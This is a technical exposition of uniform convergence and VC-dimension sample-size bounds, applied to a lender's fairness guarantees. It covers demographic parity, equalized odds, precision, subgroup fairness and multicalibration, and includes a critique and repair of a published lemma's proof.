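Chaining instead bounds the differences between patterns. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which combines work by Dudley, Haussler and Talagrand. Haussler proved that a class of VC dimension d has a set of at most (C/s)ᵈ representative patterns, for some constant C, such that every pattern disagrees with one of them on at most a fraction s of the points. This bound does not depend on n.

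We can take such sets for s = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and reach each pattern by a chain of steps from coarse representatives to finer ones. At level k, a step changes only a fraction of about 2⁻ᵏ of the labels, so its coin-weighted sum has a standard deviation of about √(2⁻ᵏ/n). The logarithm of the number of possible steps is about dk, so the union bound over that level adds about √(d/n) · √(k/2ᵏ). The factors √(k/2ᵏ) sum to about 4.1 over all levels, so the total is a constant times √(d/n), with no ln n. Alon and colleagues give the resulting sample size as order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

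The difficulty with chaining is its large constant, which Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) calculate as 60 in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*. For the lender, √(d/n) is 0.032, so the bound on the average deviation is 1.9, which is uninformative because a deviation can't exceed 1. With this constant, chaining would give a tighter bound than Vapnik's only for samples of more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ applicants. *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds* therefore uses a single chaining step, which leaves a ln ln n that behaves like a constant in practice.

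### How small the margin could be

A simple population shows that the rate √(d/n) cannot be improved. Suppose there are only ten kinds of applicant, equally common, that the lender's class shatters, and that whether each applicant repays is a fair coin flip. Every classifier then has a true error of 50%. The sample holds about 1,000 people of each kind, and the majority outcome among 1,000 coin flips typically occurs about 513 times. Some linear classifier predicts the majority outcome for all ten kinds, so its measured error is about 48.7%. The uniform deviation is therefore about 1.3 points, or 0.4 · √(d/n), which is about a sixth of the lender's best provable margin.

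Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, prove a lower bound on excess error, which is how much worse the chosen classifier is than the best one in the class. For every class of VC dimension d and every learner that outputs a member of the class, some distribution makes the average excess error at least about 0.17 · √(d/n), once n is large compared with d. The bound applies even to learners that do not pick the classifier with the fewest training errors.

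Their hard case resembles the ten kinds of applicant. At the lender's sample size, each kind repays with probability either 51.2% or 48.8%. The majority among 1,000 records then gives the wrong prediction about 23% of the time, and each such mistake raises the error rate within that kind by 2.4 points. The average increase is 0.54 points. Probabilities further from 50% would make these mistakes rarer but larger.

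Anthony and Bartlett showed that, with probability at least 1/64, the excess is above √(d/(320n)), or 0.18 points for the lender. Kontorovich and Pinelis improve the constant from 320 to 41.3, which raises the lender's figure to 0.49 points. They also found that a textbook's claim of 1/8 in place of 320 rests on a miscalculation, and that its proof gives 512.

### Scores instead of decisions

A lender may prefer a score between −1 and 1 to a yes or no. For every scoring rule in a class, it then wants the average score on the sample to be close to the average in the population. The VC dimension does not apply to scores, so Alon and colleagues use the fat-shattering dimension at a scale γ. This is the largest number of points that can each be given a threshold so that, for every way of marking the points "above" or "below", some rule in the class scores each point at least γ/2 above or below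 its threshold, as marked.

Scores can still vary by less than γ without affecting this dimension, and these variations can depend on which applicants were sampled. For example, a rule might score every sampled applicant slightly low and everyone else slightly high. If we know the dimension only at scale γ, we cannot in general guarantee an error below γ, however large the sample. The best target is γ + ε, where ε shrinks as the sample grows.

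Earlier results either guaranteed an error of γ + ε with extra logarithms in the sample size, or reached the best sample size with a constant multiple of γ in place of γ. In their October 2026 paper, Alon and colleagues prove that order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples are enough for an error of γ + ε, the same order as for yes-or-no classifiers, and that this is optimal in general.

Standard chaining would leave an error of 4γ that no amount of data removes. It chooses the covers at different levels independently, so successive representatives can stay far apart even as each gets closer to its target. Alon and colleagues choose the covers jointly so that successive representatives come closer together. For γ = 0.05, this reduces the error that data cannot remove from 0.20 to 0.05. Their theorem leaves the constant in the sample size unspecified, so the lender cannot use it to calculate a margin.

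### What uniform convergence costs when a perfect classifier exists

When some classifier in the class makes no errors on the population, chaining does not remove the logarithm. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) reviews this case. Any classifier in the class that fits the sample perfectly has a true error of order (d/n) · ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)/n. The best possible order is d/n + ln(1/δ)/n.

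The logarithm in the bound is necessary for some learners. Suppose applicants come in 2,000 equally common kinds, the correct answer is always to reject, and the class contains every classifier that approves at most ten kinds. Its VC dimension is 10. A sample of 10,000 applicants misses about 13 kinds on average. A learner that picks a classifier approving ten of the missing kinds makes no mistakes on the sample but is wrong on 0.5% of applicants, which is five times d/n. A uniform convergence bound must hold for this classifier because it covers every classifier that fits the sample. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that every learner that must output a member of the class falls short of the best rate in some cases.

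Learners that may return a classifier outside the class can do better. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's one-inclusion graph algorithm has an average error of at most d/(n+1), or 0.1% at the lender's sample size. At 95% confidence, however, Markov's inequality turns this average into a bound of 2%, which is worse than the 1.25% from uniform convergence, and for some versions of the algorithm no much better bound holds.

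In 2015, Hanneke found the first learner with the best rate at every confidence level, which takes a majority vote over many classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the sample. Aden-Ali and colleagues studied a simpler method that splits the sample into three equal parts, fits a classifier perfectly to each, and takes the majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three are wrong, and classifiers trained on separate data seldom make the same mistakes. They proved that this method is optimal on average and conjectured that it is optimal at every confidence level. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, with an error of at most 10⁷ · (d + ln(1/δ))/n. With that constant, the lender would need 130 million applicants before the bound fell below 1.

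Mathiasen and colleagues cover the cases in between, where the best classifier in the class has an error L\* above zero. Their learner, which may also output a classifier outside the class, has an excess error of order √(L\*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n, and a known lower bound matches it. The constant in their bound is 2 · 10⁸. The known bound for picking the classifier with the fewest errors on the sample has extra factors of √ln(1/L\*) and ln(n/d) in the parts that involve d. If the best linear rule misclassifies about 15% of applicants, the √ln(1/L\*) factor is only about 1.4.

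## Guarantees for group rates and fairness gaps

The margins so far apply to rates with a fixed denominator, such as errors per 10,000 applicants. The minority acceptance rate is 650 approvals among 1,000 minority applicants, and both numbers vary from sample to sample. Another sample of 10,000 from the same population would typically contain between 940 and 1,060 minority applicants.

The basic theorem covers the share of all applicants who are both approved and in the minority, which is 6.5% for the existing rule. For every rule in the class at once, the measured share is within 0.266 of its true value. Dividing by 0.1, the minority's share of applicants, gives the approval rate among minority applicants but raises the margin to 2.66.

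Defining the fairness gap with these joint shares would avoid the division, but Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) object in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that this definition hides unfairness toward small groups. Minority repayers make up 7% of the lender's applicants, so rejecting all of them moves a joint share by at most seven points, which a lender who tolerated ten points would not detect.

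### Conditioning on who belongs to which group

Suppose we know which group each of the n applicants belongs to, and nothing else. The number c_a of applicants in group a is then fixed. Because the applicants are independent, one person's group gives no information about another person's features, so the members of group a are independent draws from that group's distribution, P(· given A = a).

The basic theorem holds for every distribution and every sample size, so it holds for this one. Given the memberships, the probability that some h in H has an empirical acceptance rate in group a more than ε from the true one is at most

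4 · Π_H(2c_a) · exp(−c_a ε²/8).

Setting this equal to δ gives the margin

ε_a = √( (8/c_a) · (ln Π_H(2c_a) + ln(4/δ)) ).

The guarantee fails with probability at most δ given any pattern of memberships, so its overall failure probability is also at most δ. The margin depends on c_a, but the lender can compute it by counting the group. If the group is empty, it has no empirical rate and the margin is infinite.

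*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* applies this argument to any rate computed within an event that does not depend on the classifier, so error rates within a group get the same margin as acceptance rates. The paper also extends the guarantee to randomized rules, which pick a classifier from H at random for each applicant. A randomized rule's deviation is an average of the deviations of the classifiers it picks from, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

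For the lender, each of the two groups gets half of δ, so both guarantees hold together with 95% confidence. The margin is 0.73 for the minority (c_a = 1,000) and 0.28 for the majority (c_a = 9,000). The tightest additive form from the last section, with a ghost sample eleven times the size of the group, lowers these margins to 0.21 and 0.08. For one classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of 0.047 and 0.016.

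*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* bounds the Rademacher complexity instead of applying the basic theorem. The resulting margin for the minority group is 0.77, of which 0.06 comes from a term that is unnecessary for acceptance rates.

#### What the argument does not need

The sample does not have to contain the groups in their true proportions. If the lender drew 5,000 applicants from each group, each group's applicants would still be independent draws from that group, and both margins would be 0.10 in the tightest form. But the lender could no longer estimate its overall error rate directly from the sample. It would have to weight the two group error rates by the groups' true shares, which it would need to know from another source.

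Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, make a related argument for counting samples group by group, because a requirement on the total sample depends on assumed group proportions. They also propose replacing the VC dimension with a smaller quantity, the SP dimension (for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity). They argue for this partly by claiming that no class can shatter a set of points as large as its VC dimension if all the points lie in one group.

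The claim is true in their example, where linear classifiers use only gender and age, because people of one gender then lie on a line. It is false for the lender because none of the nine features records an applicant's group, so the ten points that the class shatters could all be minority applicants. The proof extends each classifier to a new point with both possible labels but doesn't show that the extended classifiers belong to the class. The lender should keep using a VC dimension of 10 within each group.

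### From two rates to the demographic parity gap

The measured gap is the difference between two empirical rates. If each empirical rate is within its margin of the true rate, the measured gap differs from the true gap by at most the sum of the margins. With the basic theorem, that sum is 0.73 + 0.28 = 1.01, which rules nothing out because a gap always lies between 0 and 1. The tightest form gives 0.21 + 0.08 = 0.29. Even if the lender searches the class and finds a rule with no measured gap, this guarantee still allows a true gap of up to 29 percentage points.

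Adding the margins is wasteful, because it allows for both rates being as wrong as possible, in opposite directions, at the same time. We can run the ghost-sample proof on the gap itself. Fix the memberships, and let the ghost sample contain as many people from each group as the real one. Pair minority applicants with minority ghosts and majority applicants with majority ghosts. Swapping a pair then leaves the group counts unchanged, and each coin flip moves the difference between the two measured gaps by a bounded amount, at most 1/c₀ in either direction for a minority pair and 1/c₁ for a majority pair. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound over labelings of the pool give a failure probability of at most

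4 · Π_H(2n) · exp(−mε²/8), where 1/m = 1/c₀ + 1/c₁.

This is the basic theorem with m in the exponent. For the lender, m is 900 and the margin for the gap is 0.89. Adding majority applicants could never raise m above 1,000, the size of the minority.

The same quantity appears in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025), which bounds the average error of a measured demographic parity gap using the information that the chosen classifier carries about the sample. The bound contains the term 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ count the two groups in part of the data. The paper claims to be the first to link this error explicitly to group imbalance. That seems too strong, since Woodworth and colleagues included the share of the rarest combination of group and outcome in their bound eight years earlier.

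Fixing one rule in advance makes the gap much easier to measure. Hoeffding's inequality applied directly to the difference of the two averages gives

√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ),

which is 0.045 for the lender. The existing rule's measured gap of 13 points therefore means a true gap between 8.5 and 17.5 points. The four-fifths rule is harder to settle. The minority's true acceptance rate lies between 60.3% and 69.7%, and the majority's between 76.4% and 79.6%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 76% to 91%. The lender cannot tell whether its rule passes.

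#### Separate rules for each group

Adding the two group margins gives a tighter bound on the gap when the lender uses one linear rule for the minority and another for the majority. Only one linear rule applies to each group, so the group margins don't change, and their sum is still 1.01. The proof that treats the gap as a whole has to count pairs of rules, which raises the logarithm of the count from 84 to 144 and the margin from 0.89 to 1.15.

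### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Equal opportunity compares acceptance rates among people who repay, so the lender conditions on each applicant's outcome as well as group. The features of each group's repayers are then independent draws from that group's distribution of repayers, and c_a becomes the number of sampled repayers in group a. The lender has 700 minority and 7,200 majority repayers. The tightest form of the bound gives margins of 0.25 for the minority rate and 0.09 for the majority rate, which add up to 0.34 for the gap. For the existing rule, which was fixed in advance, the margin for the gap is 0.054, so the measured gap of 10 points corresponds to a true gap between 4.6 and 15.4 points.

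Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed along with equal opportunity, also requires equal acceptance rates among people who default. Woodworth and colleagues measure the violation by the larger of the two gaps. They ask only that this number be small, because a finite sample can never establish that it is exactly zero in the population, and exact equality is usually unattainable even in the sample. With 700 repayers in one group and 7,200 in the other, the two acceptance rates can be equal only if both are whole-number percentages.

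The second gap is the harder one to estimate, because defaulters are rare.

| Applicants | Minority | Majority | Measured gap | Margin, existing rule | Margin, whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers | 560 of 700 approved (80%) | 6,480 of 7,200 approved (90%) | 10 points | 0.059 | 0.34 |
| Defaulters | 90 of 300 approved (30%) | 540 of 1,800 approved (30%) | 0 points | 0.092 | 0.53 |

The existing rule's margin for repayers is 0.059 here rather than 0.054 because the table splits δ over the two gaps. The existing rule has no measured gap among defaulters, but the true gap could be as large as nine points. A rule found by searching the class could also have no measured gap among defaulters and a true gap of 53 points.

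For one classifier, Woodworth and colleagues prove a margin of 2 · √(ln(16/δ)/(nP)), where P is the probability of the rarest combination of group and outcome. Here that combination is minority defaulters, who are 3% of the sample. If that is also their true share, the margin is 0.28, three times the one in the table. The largest part of the difference, a factor of about 1.9, comes from adding two group margins, each computed as if its group were as small as the rarest combination. Replacing the observed counts with half their expected values accounts for another factor of 1.4.

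They also turn the margin into a test for discrimination, which flags a classifier when its measured violation exceeds half of some tolerance α. Distinguishing a violation of zero from one of at least 0.1 takes about 345,000 applicants with their constants and about 34,000 with the formula behind the table.

#### Other ways to control the class

The conditioning step also works with bounds that do not count labelings. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) discusses a 2020 bound by Oneto and colleagues, who consider only each group's positives and take a union bound over the two groups, much as the lender does with its repayers. They use a PAC-Bayesian bound instead of the growth function, and it loosens as the learner's final distribution over classifiers moves further from a prior distribution. Their bound cannot be computed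 in practice because the prior they chose depends on the true error and the true gap, which are unknown.

### A published lemma and its repair

Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *FLEA*, study fair learning from several data sources, some of which may be corrupted. Their analysis rests on a lemma about clean data. Let τ be the smaller of the two group shares. For n at least 8 · ln(8/δ)/τ and at least d/2, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier's measured demographic parity gap is within

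16 · √( 2 · (d ln(2en/d) + ln(24/δ)) / (nτ) )

of its true gap. The product nτ is the expected size of the smaller group, so the lemma has the right shape.

For the lender, with τ = 0.1, the lemma's margin is 6.9. The gap has a sign that shows which group the rule favors, and two such gaps can differ by at most 2, so the lemma guarantees nothing here. A margin of 0.1 would require 94 million applicants.

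#### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof starts with a single classifier. It splits the probability of a large deviation according to which applicants belong to group a, using a technique credited to Woodworth and colleagues and to *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*.

1. Patterns in which the group has at most half of its expected nP_a members, where P_a is the group's share, have a total probability of at most exp(−nP_a/8), by Chernoff's inequality.
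2. For every other pattern, the members are independent draws from their group, and Hoeffding's inequality applies with a count above nP_a/2.

The first step uses Chernoff's inequality because Hoeffding's gives a much weaker bound for small groups. Hoeffding's inequality applied to the count would give exp(−nP_a²/2), in which the share is squared. For a group with a 3% share in a sample of 10,000, the probability of falling below half the expected size is then at most 0.011, compared with about 10⁻¹⁶ under Chernoff's. The squared share also appears in some published conditions. *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank* (2021) proves a bound for a single predictor in search rankings that holds only when the sample exceeds 8 · ln(8/δ)/P², where P is the share of the rarest combination of group and label. At P = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, that is about 45,000 records.

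Up to this point, the argument of Iofinova and colleagues is sound, if loose. It gives the lender's existing rule a margin of 0.39, where the direct use of Hoeffding's inequality gave 0.045. To extend the argument from one classifier to the class, they add a ghost sample, multiply by Π_H(2n), and then apply the one-classifier bound to the real and ghost samples while both are still random. This step fails in general because no fixed list of Π_H(2n) classifiers represents every pool, as the section on the guarantee showed with classifiers that approve only finite lists of points. They describe this extension as essentially identical to the one in Konstantinov and Lampert's paper on corrupted data.

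The basic proof fixes the pool and then flips a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its members. Doing this with arbitrary pairs would not be enough here, because a pair might consist of one minority and one majority applicant. Swapping them would change the denominators of both groups' rates in both samples, so the difference between the two measured gaps would no longer be a sum of independent terms.

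#### The repaired version

Pairing within groups removes the obstacle, and we already paired this way to derive the bound for the gap above. We now replace the observed counts with group shares to put the result in the same form as the published lemma.

With probability at least 1 − 2 · exp(−nτ/8), both groups have at least half of their expected members. In that case 1/c₀ + 1/c₁ is at most 4/(nτ), so m is at least nτ/4, and the conditional bound is at most 4 · Π_H(2n) · exp(−nτε²/32). For ε up to 2, the term 2 · exp(−nτ/8) is at most 2 · exp(−nτε²/32), and larger deviations are impossible. Adding the two parts gives, for every ε > 0 and every n,

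P(some h has a measured gap more than ε from its true gap) ≤ 6 · Π_H(2n) · exp(−nτε²/32).

Solving for the margin gives

4 · √( 2 · (ln Π_H(2n) + ln(6/δ)) / (nτ) ).

The factor 16 is now 4, the 24 is now 6, and the condition on n relative to τ is gone. The new margin is always smaller than the published one, so the published lemma is true even though its proof is flawed.

The published proof loses its factor of 4 in stages. After the ghost-sample step, it compares each of the two measured gaps with the true gap, and then each group's rate with its true rate, halving the allowed deviation both times. It also weakens Hoeffding's exponent by a factor of 8 so that it can merge that term with Chernoff's. (One exponent in the last lines contains 516 where the calculation gives 512, but the final formula is consistent with 512.)

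| Guarantee for the demographic parity gap | Margin, n = 10,000 | Applicants for a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published lemma | 6.9 | 94 million |
| Repaired lemma, using group shares | 1.7 | 4.8 million |
| Basic theorem for each group, margins added | 1.01 | 1.75 million |
| Basic theorem for the gap, using group counts | 0.89 | 1.2 million |
| Ghost sample of 11c_a for each group, margins added | 0.29 | 110,000 |
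| One rule fixed in advance | 0.045 | 2,050 |

The last column assumes that the minority is exactly 10% of the sample. The repaired lemma is useful for planning a study, when the lender knows the group shares but not the counts. Once the lender has the records, it should use the counts, which cut the margin almost in half.

### Small groups in real data

A better proof cannot remove the dependence on group size. Woodworth and colleagues point out that if some combination of group and outcome is rare, the sample must contain enough people with that combination for their measured rate to be close to the true one. They see this as a reason to seek out data on minority populations.

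Balashankar and Lees (2019), in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, counted the records in subgroups of two data sets common in fairness research. Their bounds concern individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar treatment, but the counts also show how little data a group guarantee may have to rely on. In the Adult census data, the smallest of four groups by race and sex was Black women, with 2,129 records. The German Credit data had 548 single men, 310 women in a combined separated-or-married category, 92 married men, 50 separated men and no single women.

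For the 50 separated men, the margin for a single rule fixed in advance is 0.19. The data had 61 features after Balashankar and Lees encoded the categories as separate columns. Linear classifiers on 61 features can give 50 people every possible labeling if their feature vectors are linearly independent. The acceptance rate in that group could then be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on the classifier, and no guarantee for the whole class would be possible.

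The Adult data had 108 columns after encoding, so linear classifiers have a VC dimension of at most 109. For the 2,129 Black women, the margin for the whole class is about 0.42 even in the tightest form, compared with 0.03 for one rule fixed in advance.

Neither approach works for the single women, because their group is empty and has no measured rate. The groups here were defined beforehand. Checking a large family of overlapping groups adds another count to the bound, which the next section works out.

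### Precision, and other rates that depend on who is approved

Precision within a group is the share of its approved members who repay. The existing rule's precision is 560/650 = 86.2% for the minority and 6,480/7,020 = 92.3% for the majority. Predictive parity is the fairness criterion that these two precisions be equal.

Conditioning still works for the existing rule because the lender wrote it before drawing the sample. The approved minority applicants are therefore 650 independent draws from the population of minority applicants the rule approves. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.056 for the gap, so the measured difference of 6.2 points corresponds to a true difference between 0.6 and 11.7 points.

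The argument fails for a whole class because each classifier approves a different set of people, so there is no single pattern of memberships to condition on. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* excludes predictive parity and calibration, a criterion that compares scores with outcomes, because both would need a conditioning event that depends on the classifier.

A better proof would not remove this obstacle. A linear rule can approve exactly one sampled applicant if that applicant's features are extreme enough. If that person defaulted, the rule's measured precision is zero, even though most people it would approve in the population may repay. Larger samples also have extreme points, so no single margin that shrinks as the sample size n grows can cover the precision of every rule in the class. A valid margin must be wider for rules that approve few people.

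#### Bounding the two parts separately

The remedy is to express precision through rates whose denominators do not depend on the classifier, and to bound each of those uniformly. Condition on group membership as before. Within the group, let u be the probability that the classifier approves a person who repays, and w the probability that it approves a person who defaults. Its true precision is q = u/(u + w). Write û and ŵ for the frequencies in the sample and v̂ = û + ŵ for the measured acceptance rate. Then

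û/v̂ − q = [ (1 − q)(û − u) − q(ŵ − w) ] / v̂.

If û and ŵ are each within ε of their true values for every classifier, the numerator on the right is at most (1 − q)ε + qε = ε in absolute value, so every classifier's measured precision is within ε/v̂ of its true precision. Bounding the errors in û and v̂ by ε instead would give a margin up to twice as large.

On n points, the class produces at most Π_H(n) patterns of "approved and repaid" and at most Π_H(n) patterns of "approved and defaulted", so the earlier margins apply with δ split four ways. The tightest form gives ε = 0.215 for the minority and 0.080 for the majority. For a rule that approves 65% of the minority and 78% of the majority, the precision margins are 0.33 and 0.10, which add up to a margin of 0.43 for the precision gap. For a rule that approves 20% of the minority, the minority's precision margin is above 1.

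When a rule approves few people, u and w are small, and relative bounds are the better choice. With a relative bound, the margin grows like 1/√v̂ instead of 1/v̂ as approvals become rarer. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) uses relative bounds for a similar problem, estimating how often a set of predicted labels contains the correct one within a group that an algorithm has learned from data. The denominator again depends on a group that the sample helped to choose, and the proof applies a relative VC bound to the numerator and then to the denominator.

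Suppose the lender's search finds a rule that approves 900 of the 9,000 majority applicants, of whom 828 repaid, for a measured precision of 92%. The additive margin of 0.080 guarantees a true precision of 12%. Portier's relative inequalities from the last section raise this guarantee to 38%. If the lender had fixed the rule in advance, it could guarantee at least 87%.

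## Checking many overlapping groups at once

So far the lender has compared two groups that it named before drawing the sample. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) show in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that such a comparison can miss unfairness to subgroups. Suppose a population is half black and half white, with equally many men and women of each race. A classifier that approves exactly the black men and the white women approves 50% of men, 50% of women, 50% of black people and 50% of white people, but it rejects every black woman and every white man. Kearns, Neel and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen by accident or by design.

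No classifier that wrongly rejects anyone could be fair to every conceivable subgroup, because the people it wrongly rejects form a subgroup with an acceptance rate of 0%. The lender therefore has to fix a class G of groups before seeing the sample, as it does with classifiers, and the guarantee covers every group in G.

### A long list costs little

Suppose the lender's records also contain ten yes/no attributes, such as whether the applicant is married and whether they are over 60. For each attribute, a group can include only applicants with a yes, only applicants with a no, or both. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 overlapping groups. The lender can split δ equally among them and apply the last section's within-group guarantee to each one.

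For a group with 200 sampled members, the tightest additive form gives every linear classifier a margin of 0.43 if this is the only group checked, and 0.46 if 59,049 groups are checked. For the existing rule, which the lender fixed in advance, the margin rises from 0.10 to 0.19. The margin depends on the number of groups only through its natural logarithm, which is about 11 here.

Group size matters much more than the number of groups. Ten attributes divide 10,000 applicants into 1,024 full combinations of about ten people each. For a group of ten, the existing rule's margin is 0.86.

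### Weighting violations by group size

Groups defined by age ranges, or by weighted combinations of several attributes, can't be listed and checked one by one because there are infinitely many of them. Any guarantee for such a class must take group size into account. If G contains every age range and the records give exact ages, some range contains exactly one sampled applicant. That range's measured acceptance rate is 0% or 100%, whatever its true rate is.

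Kearns and colleagues deal with this by multiplying each disparity by the size of the group. Write g(x) = 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let

α(g) = P(g = 1) and β(g, h) = |P(h = 1) − P(h = 1 given g = 1)|.

A classifier h satisfies statistical parity subgroup fairness with tolerance γ if α(g) · β(g, h) ≤ γ for every group g in G. Each group is compared with the whole population, so no second group is needed. In the false positive version, α(g) is the probability of belonging to the group and having true label 0, and β(g, h) is the difference between the group's false positive rate and the population's.

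For the lender's existing rule, the minority's weighted violation is 0.1 × (0.767 − 0.65) = 0.0117, and the majority's is 0.9 × (0.78 − 0.767), which is also 0.0117. A group and its complement always have the same weighted violation, because

α(g) · β(g, h) = |P(h = 1, g = 1) − P(h = 1) · P(g = 1)|.

The right-hand side is the absolute covariance between the decision and group membership. It can't exceed 1/4, so a margin of 0.25 or more guarantees nothing.

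### Counting pairs of classifier and group

Kearns and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured and true weighted violations of every pair (h, g) differ by at most a quantity of order

√( ((d_H + d_G) · ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where d_H and d_G are the VC dimensions of the two classes. The theorem for false positive rates has the same form.

The proof treats "approved and in the group" as a single event. By the product rule, this event has at most Π_H(n) · Π_G(n) patterns on n points, so the logarithms of the two counts add. If the lender's group class has VC dimension 5, Sauer's lemma bounds the logarithm of its count by about 45 for 20,000 applicants, which raises the total from 84 to 129. The margin for the share of applicants who are approved group members then rises from 0.27 to 0.33 in the basic theorem and from 0.076 to 0.093 in the tightest additive form.

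Kearns and colleagues use a longer argument that gives a wider margin. They bound the VC dimension of the class of joint events and then apply a standard theorem to that class. In the lender's case, Sauer's exact sums give an upper bound of 58 on this VC dimension, well above 10 + 5. The growth function of a class with VC dimension 58 can have a logarithm of 394, which would raise the basic margin to 0.56.

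Their written proof also covers only the joint event, although the lender must estimate the product P(h = 1) · P(g = 1) in the violation too. The gap is easy to fill by bounding the errors in four measured shares: approved members, rejected members, approved non-members and rejected non-members. The error in the measured violation is a weighted average of these four errors, some with their signs reversed, minus the error in the acceptance rate times the error in the group's share. If all four shares are within ε of their true values, the average is at most ε. The four errors also sum to zero, so the product is at most ε². Covering four events per pair adds ln 4 to the logarithm, and the lender's margin for the weighted violation is then 0.10.

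So if the lender searches H for a rule with no measured violation on any group in G, the rule it finds could still accept one half of the population at a rate 41 percentage points below the other half's. If the lender only audits its existing rule, the margin falls to 0.06, because only the group varies.

### What the weighting hides

The weighting lets the guarantee cover very small groups, but the guarantee is weak for them. The table assumes a tolerance of γ = 0.01 and a rule that accepts 76.7% of all applicants.

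| Group's share | Members in the sample | Shortfall that the tolerance permits | Weighted violation if the rule rejects the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 5 points | 0.153 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 points | 0.077 |
| 2% | 200 | 50 points | 0.015 |
| 1% | 100 | no limit | 0.008 |

A rule that rejects every member of a 2% group has a weighted violation of 0.015, only slightly worse than the existing rule's 0.012 for the minority, whose acceptance rate is 11.7 points below average. The weighting shrinks false-positive violations even more, because only defaulters count. A 2% group with the average default rate has about 42 defaulters in the sample, and approving all of them gives a violation of 0.003.

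Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows small groups to be ignored, and argue that statistical estimation requires this. That seems right, but the required sample size also depends heavily on how the lender specifies the groups. Suppose the lender wants its estimate of the acceptance rate in a 2% group to be within 10 percentage points of the true value for every linear classifier. If it names the group in advance, it needs about 5,500 members of that group, or 270,000 applicants. If the group can be any 2% group in a class of VC dimension 5, dividing the additive margin by the group's share requires 39 million applicants. Portier's relative bounds reduce this to about 3 million. The additive approach needs so many more applicants because its sample size grows with the inverse square of the group's share, while the sample sizes for the other two approaches grow with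 the inverse.

### Finding the worst group

An audit also has to find the group with the largest violation, and the class may be far too large to search one group at a time. Kearns and colleagues show that this search is equivalent to a learning problem. Suppose a rule approves exactly half of all applicants, and someone guesses each decision from group membership alone, saying "approved" for members and "rejected" for everyone else. The guesses are right with probability

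1/2 + 2 · (P(h = 1, g = 1) − P(h = 1) · P(g = 1)).

The worst group, or its complement, is therefore the best predictor of the rule's decisions. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a group that predicts them even slightly better than chance when the groups are defined by ANDs of yes/no attributes or by linear classifiers.

The hardness result concerns the worst case, and ordinary regression worked well enough in the experiment, which used data on 1,994 American communities to predict which had high rates of violent crime. The experiment treated 18 attributes as protected, most of them about race, and split each at its mean to get 36 groups. After 13 rounds of training with the algorithm from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, the classifier's false positive rates differed by less than 0.03 across the 36 groups.

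An audit over all linear combinations of the 18 attributes then found a subgroup with 67% of the communities and a false positive rate 0.26 above the overall rate. These were roughly the communities whose police forces had a relatively high share of Black or Hispanic officers or a relatively low share of Asian officers. About 30% of communities counted as high-crime, so at least 37% were both in the subgroup and low-crime. The weighted violation was therefore at least 0.097, over three times the largest tolerance (0.029) in their own training runs.

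The analysis treats the 1,994 communities as the entire population, so its finding is exact for them. Extending it to a larger population with a uniform bound would be hard. Linear classifiers on all 122 features have VC dimension 123 and the group class has VC dimension 19, so even the tightest additive margin is about 0.5, twice the largest possible violation.

### Multicalibration

Some lenders want a score instead of a decision. A score is calibrated if 30% of the applicants who receive 0.3 repay, and likewise for every other value. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a class as well as overall.

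Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, bound the gap between measured and true calibration error for every predictor in a class. They call a group combined with a score level a category. Their guarantee covers categories where the group makes up at least a share s of the population and at least a share t of the group receives that score. For finite lists of predictors and groups, it is enough to have

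n ≥ (8 / (ε² · s · t)) · ln( 8 · |G| · |H| / (δλ) ),

where |G| and |H| are the numbers of groups and predictors and λ is the width of a score level. With 20 groups, 1,000 predictors, ten score levels, s = t = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 1.4 million applicants.

Most of that comes from loose constants. There are 200,000 combinations of predictor, group and level. Since the lists are fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the members of each category, and a margin of 0.1 for all the categories at once requires 795 members in each. A category with 1% of the population has that many members in a sample of about 80,000 applicants. In the lender's sample of 10,000, it has about 100 members and a margin of 0.28.

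Infinite classes cause the same difficulty as precision in the last section, because each predictor decides who belongs to a category. Shabat and colleagues also write the rate as a ratio and bound its two parts separately, which changes the factor 1/t in the sample size to 1/t². They measure the class by its graph dimension, a version of the VC dimension for predictors with several possible outputs. They prove that at least order ln(1/δ)/(ε² · s · t) samples are necessary, so the dependence on ε and s is the best possible. Their bounds do not settle whether infinite classes need the second factor of 1/t. They warn that regulators should not apply the guarantee to groups smaller than s.

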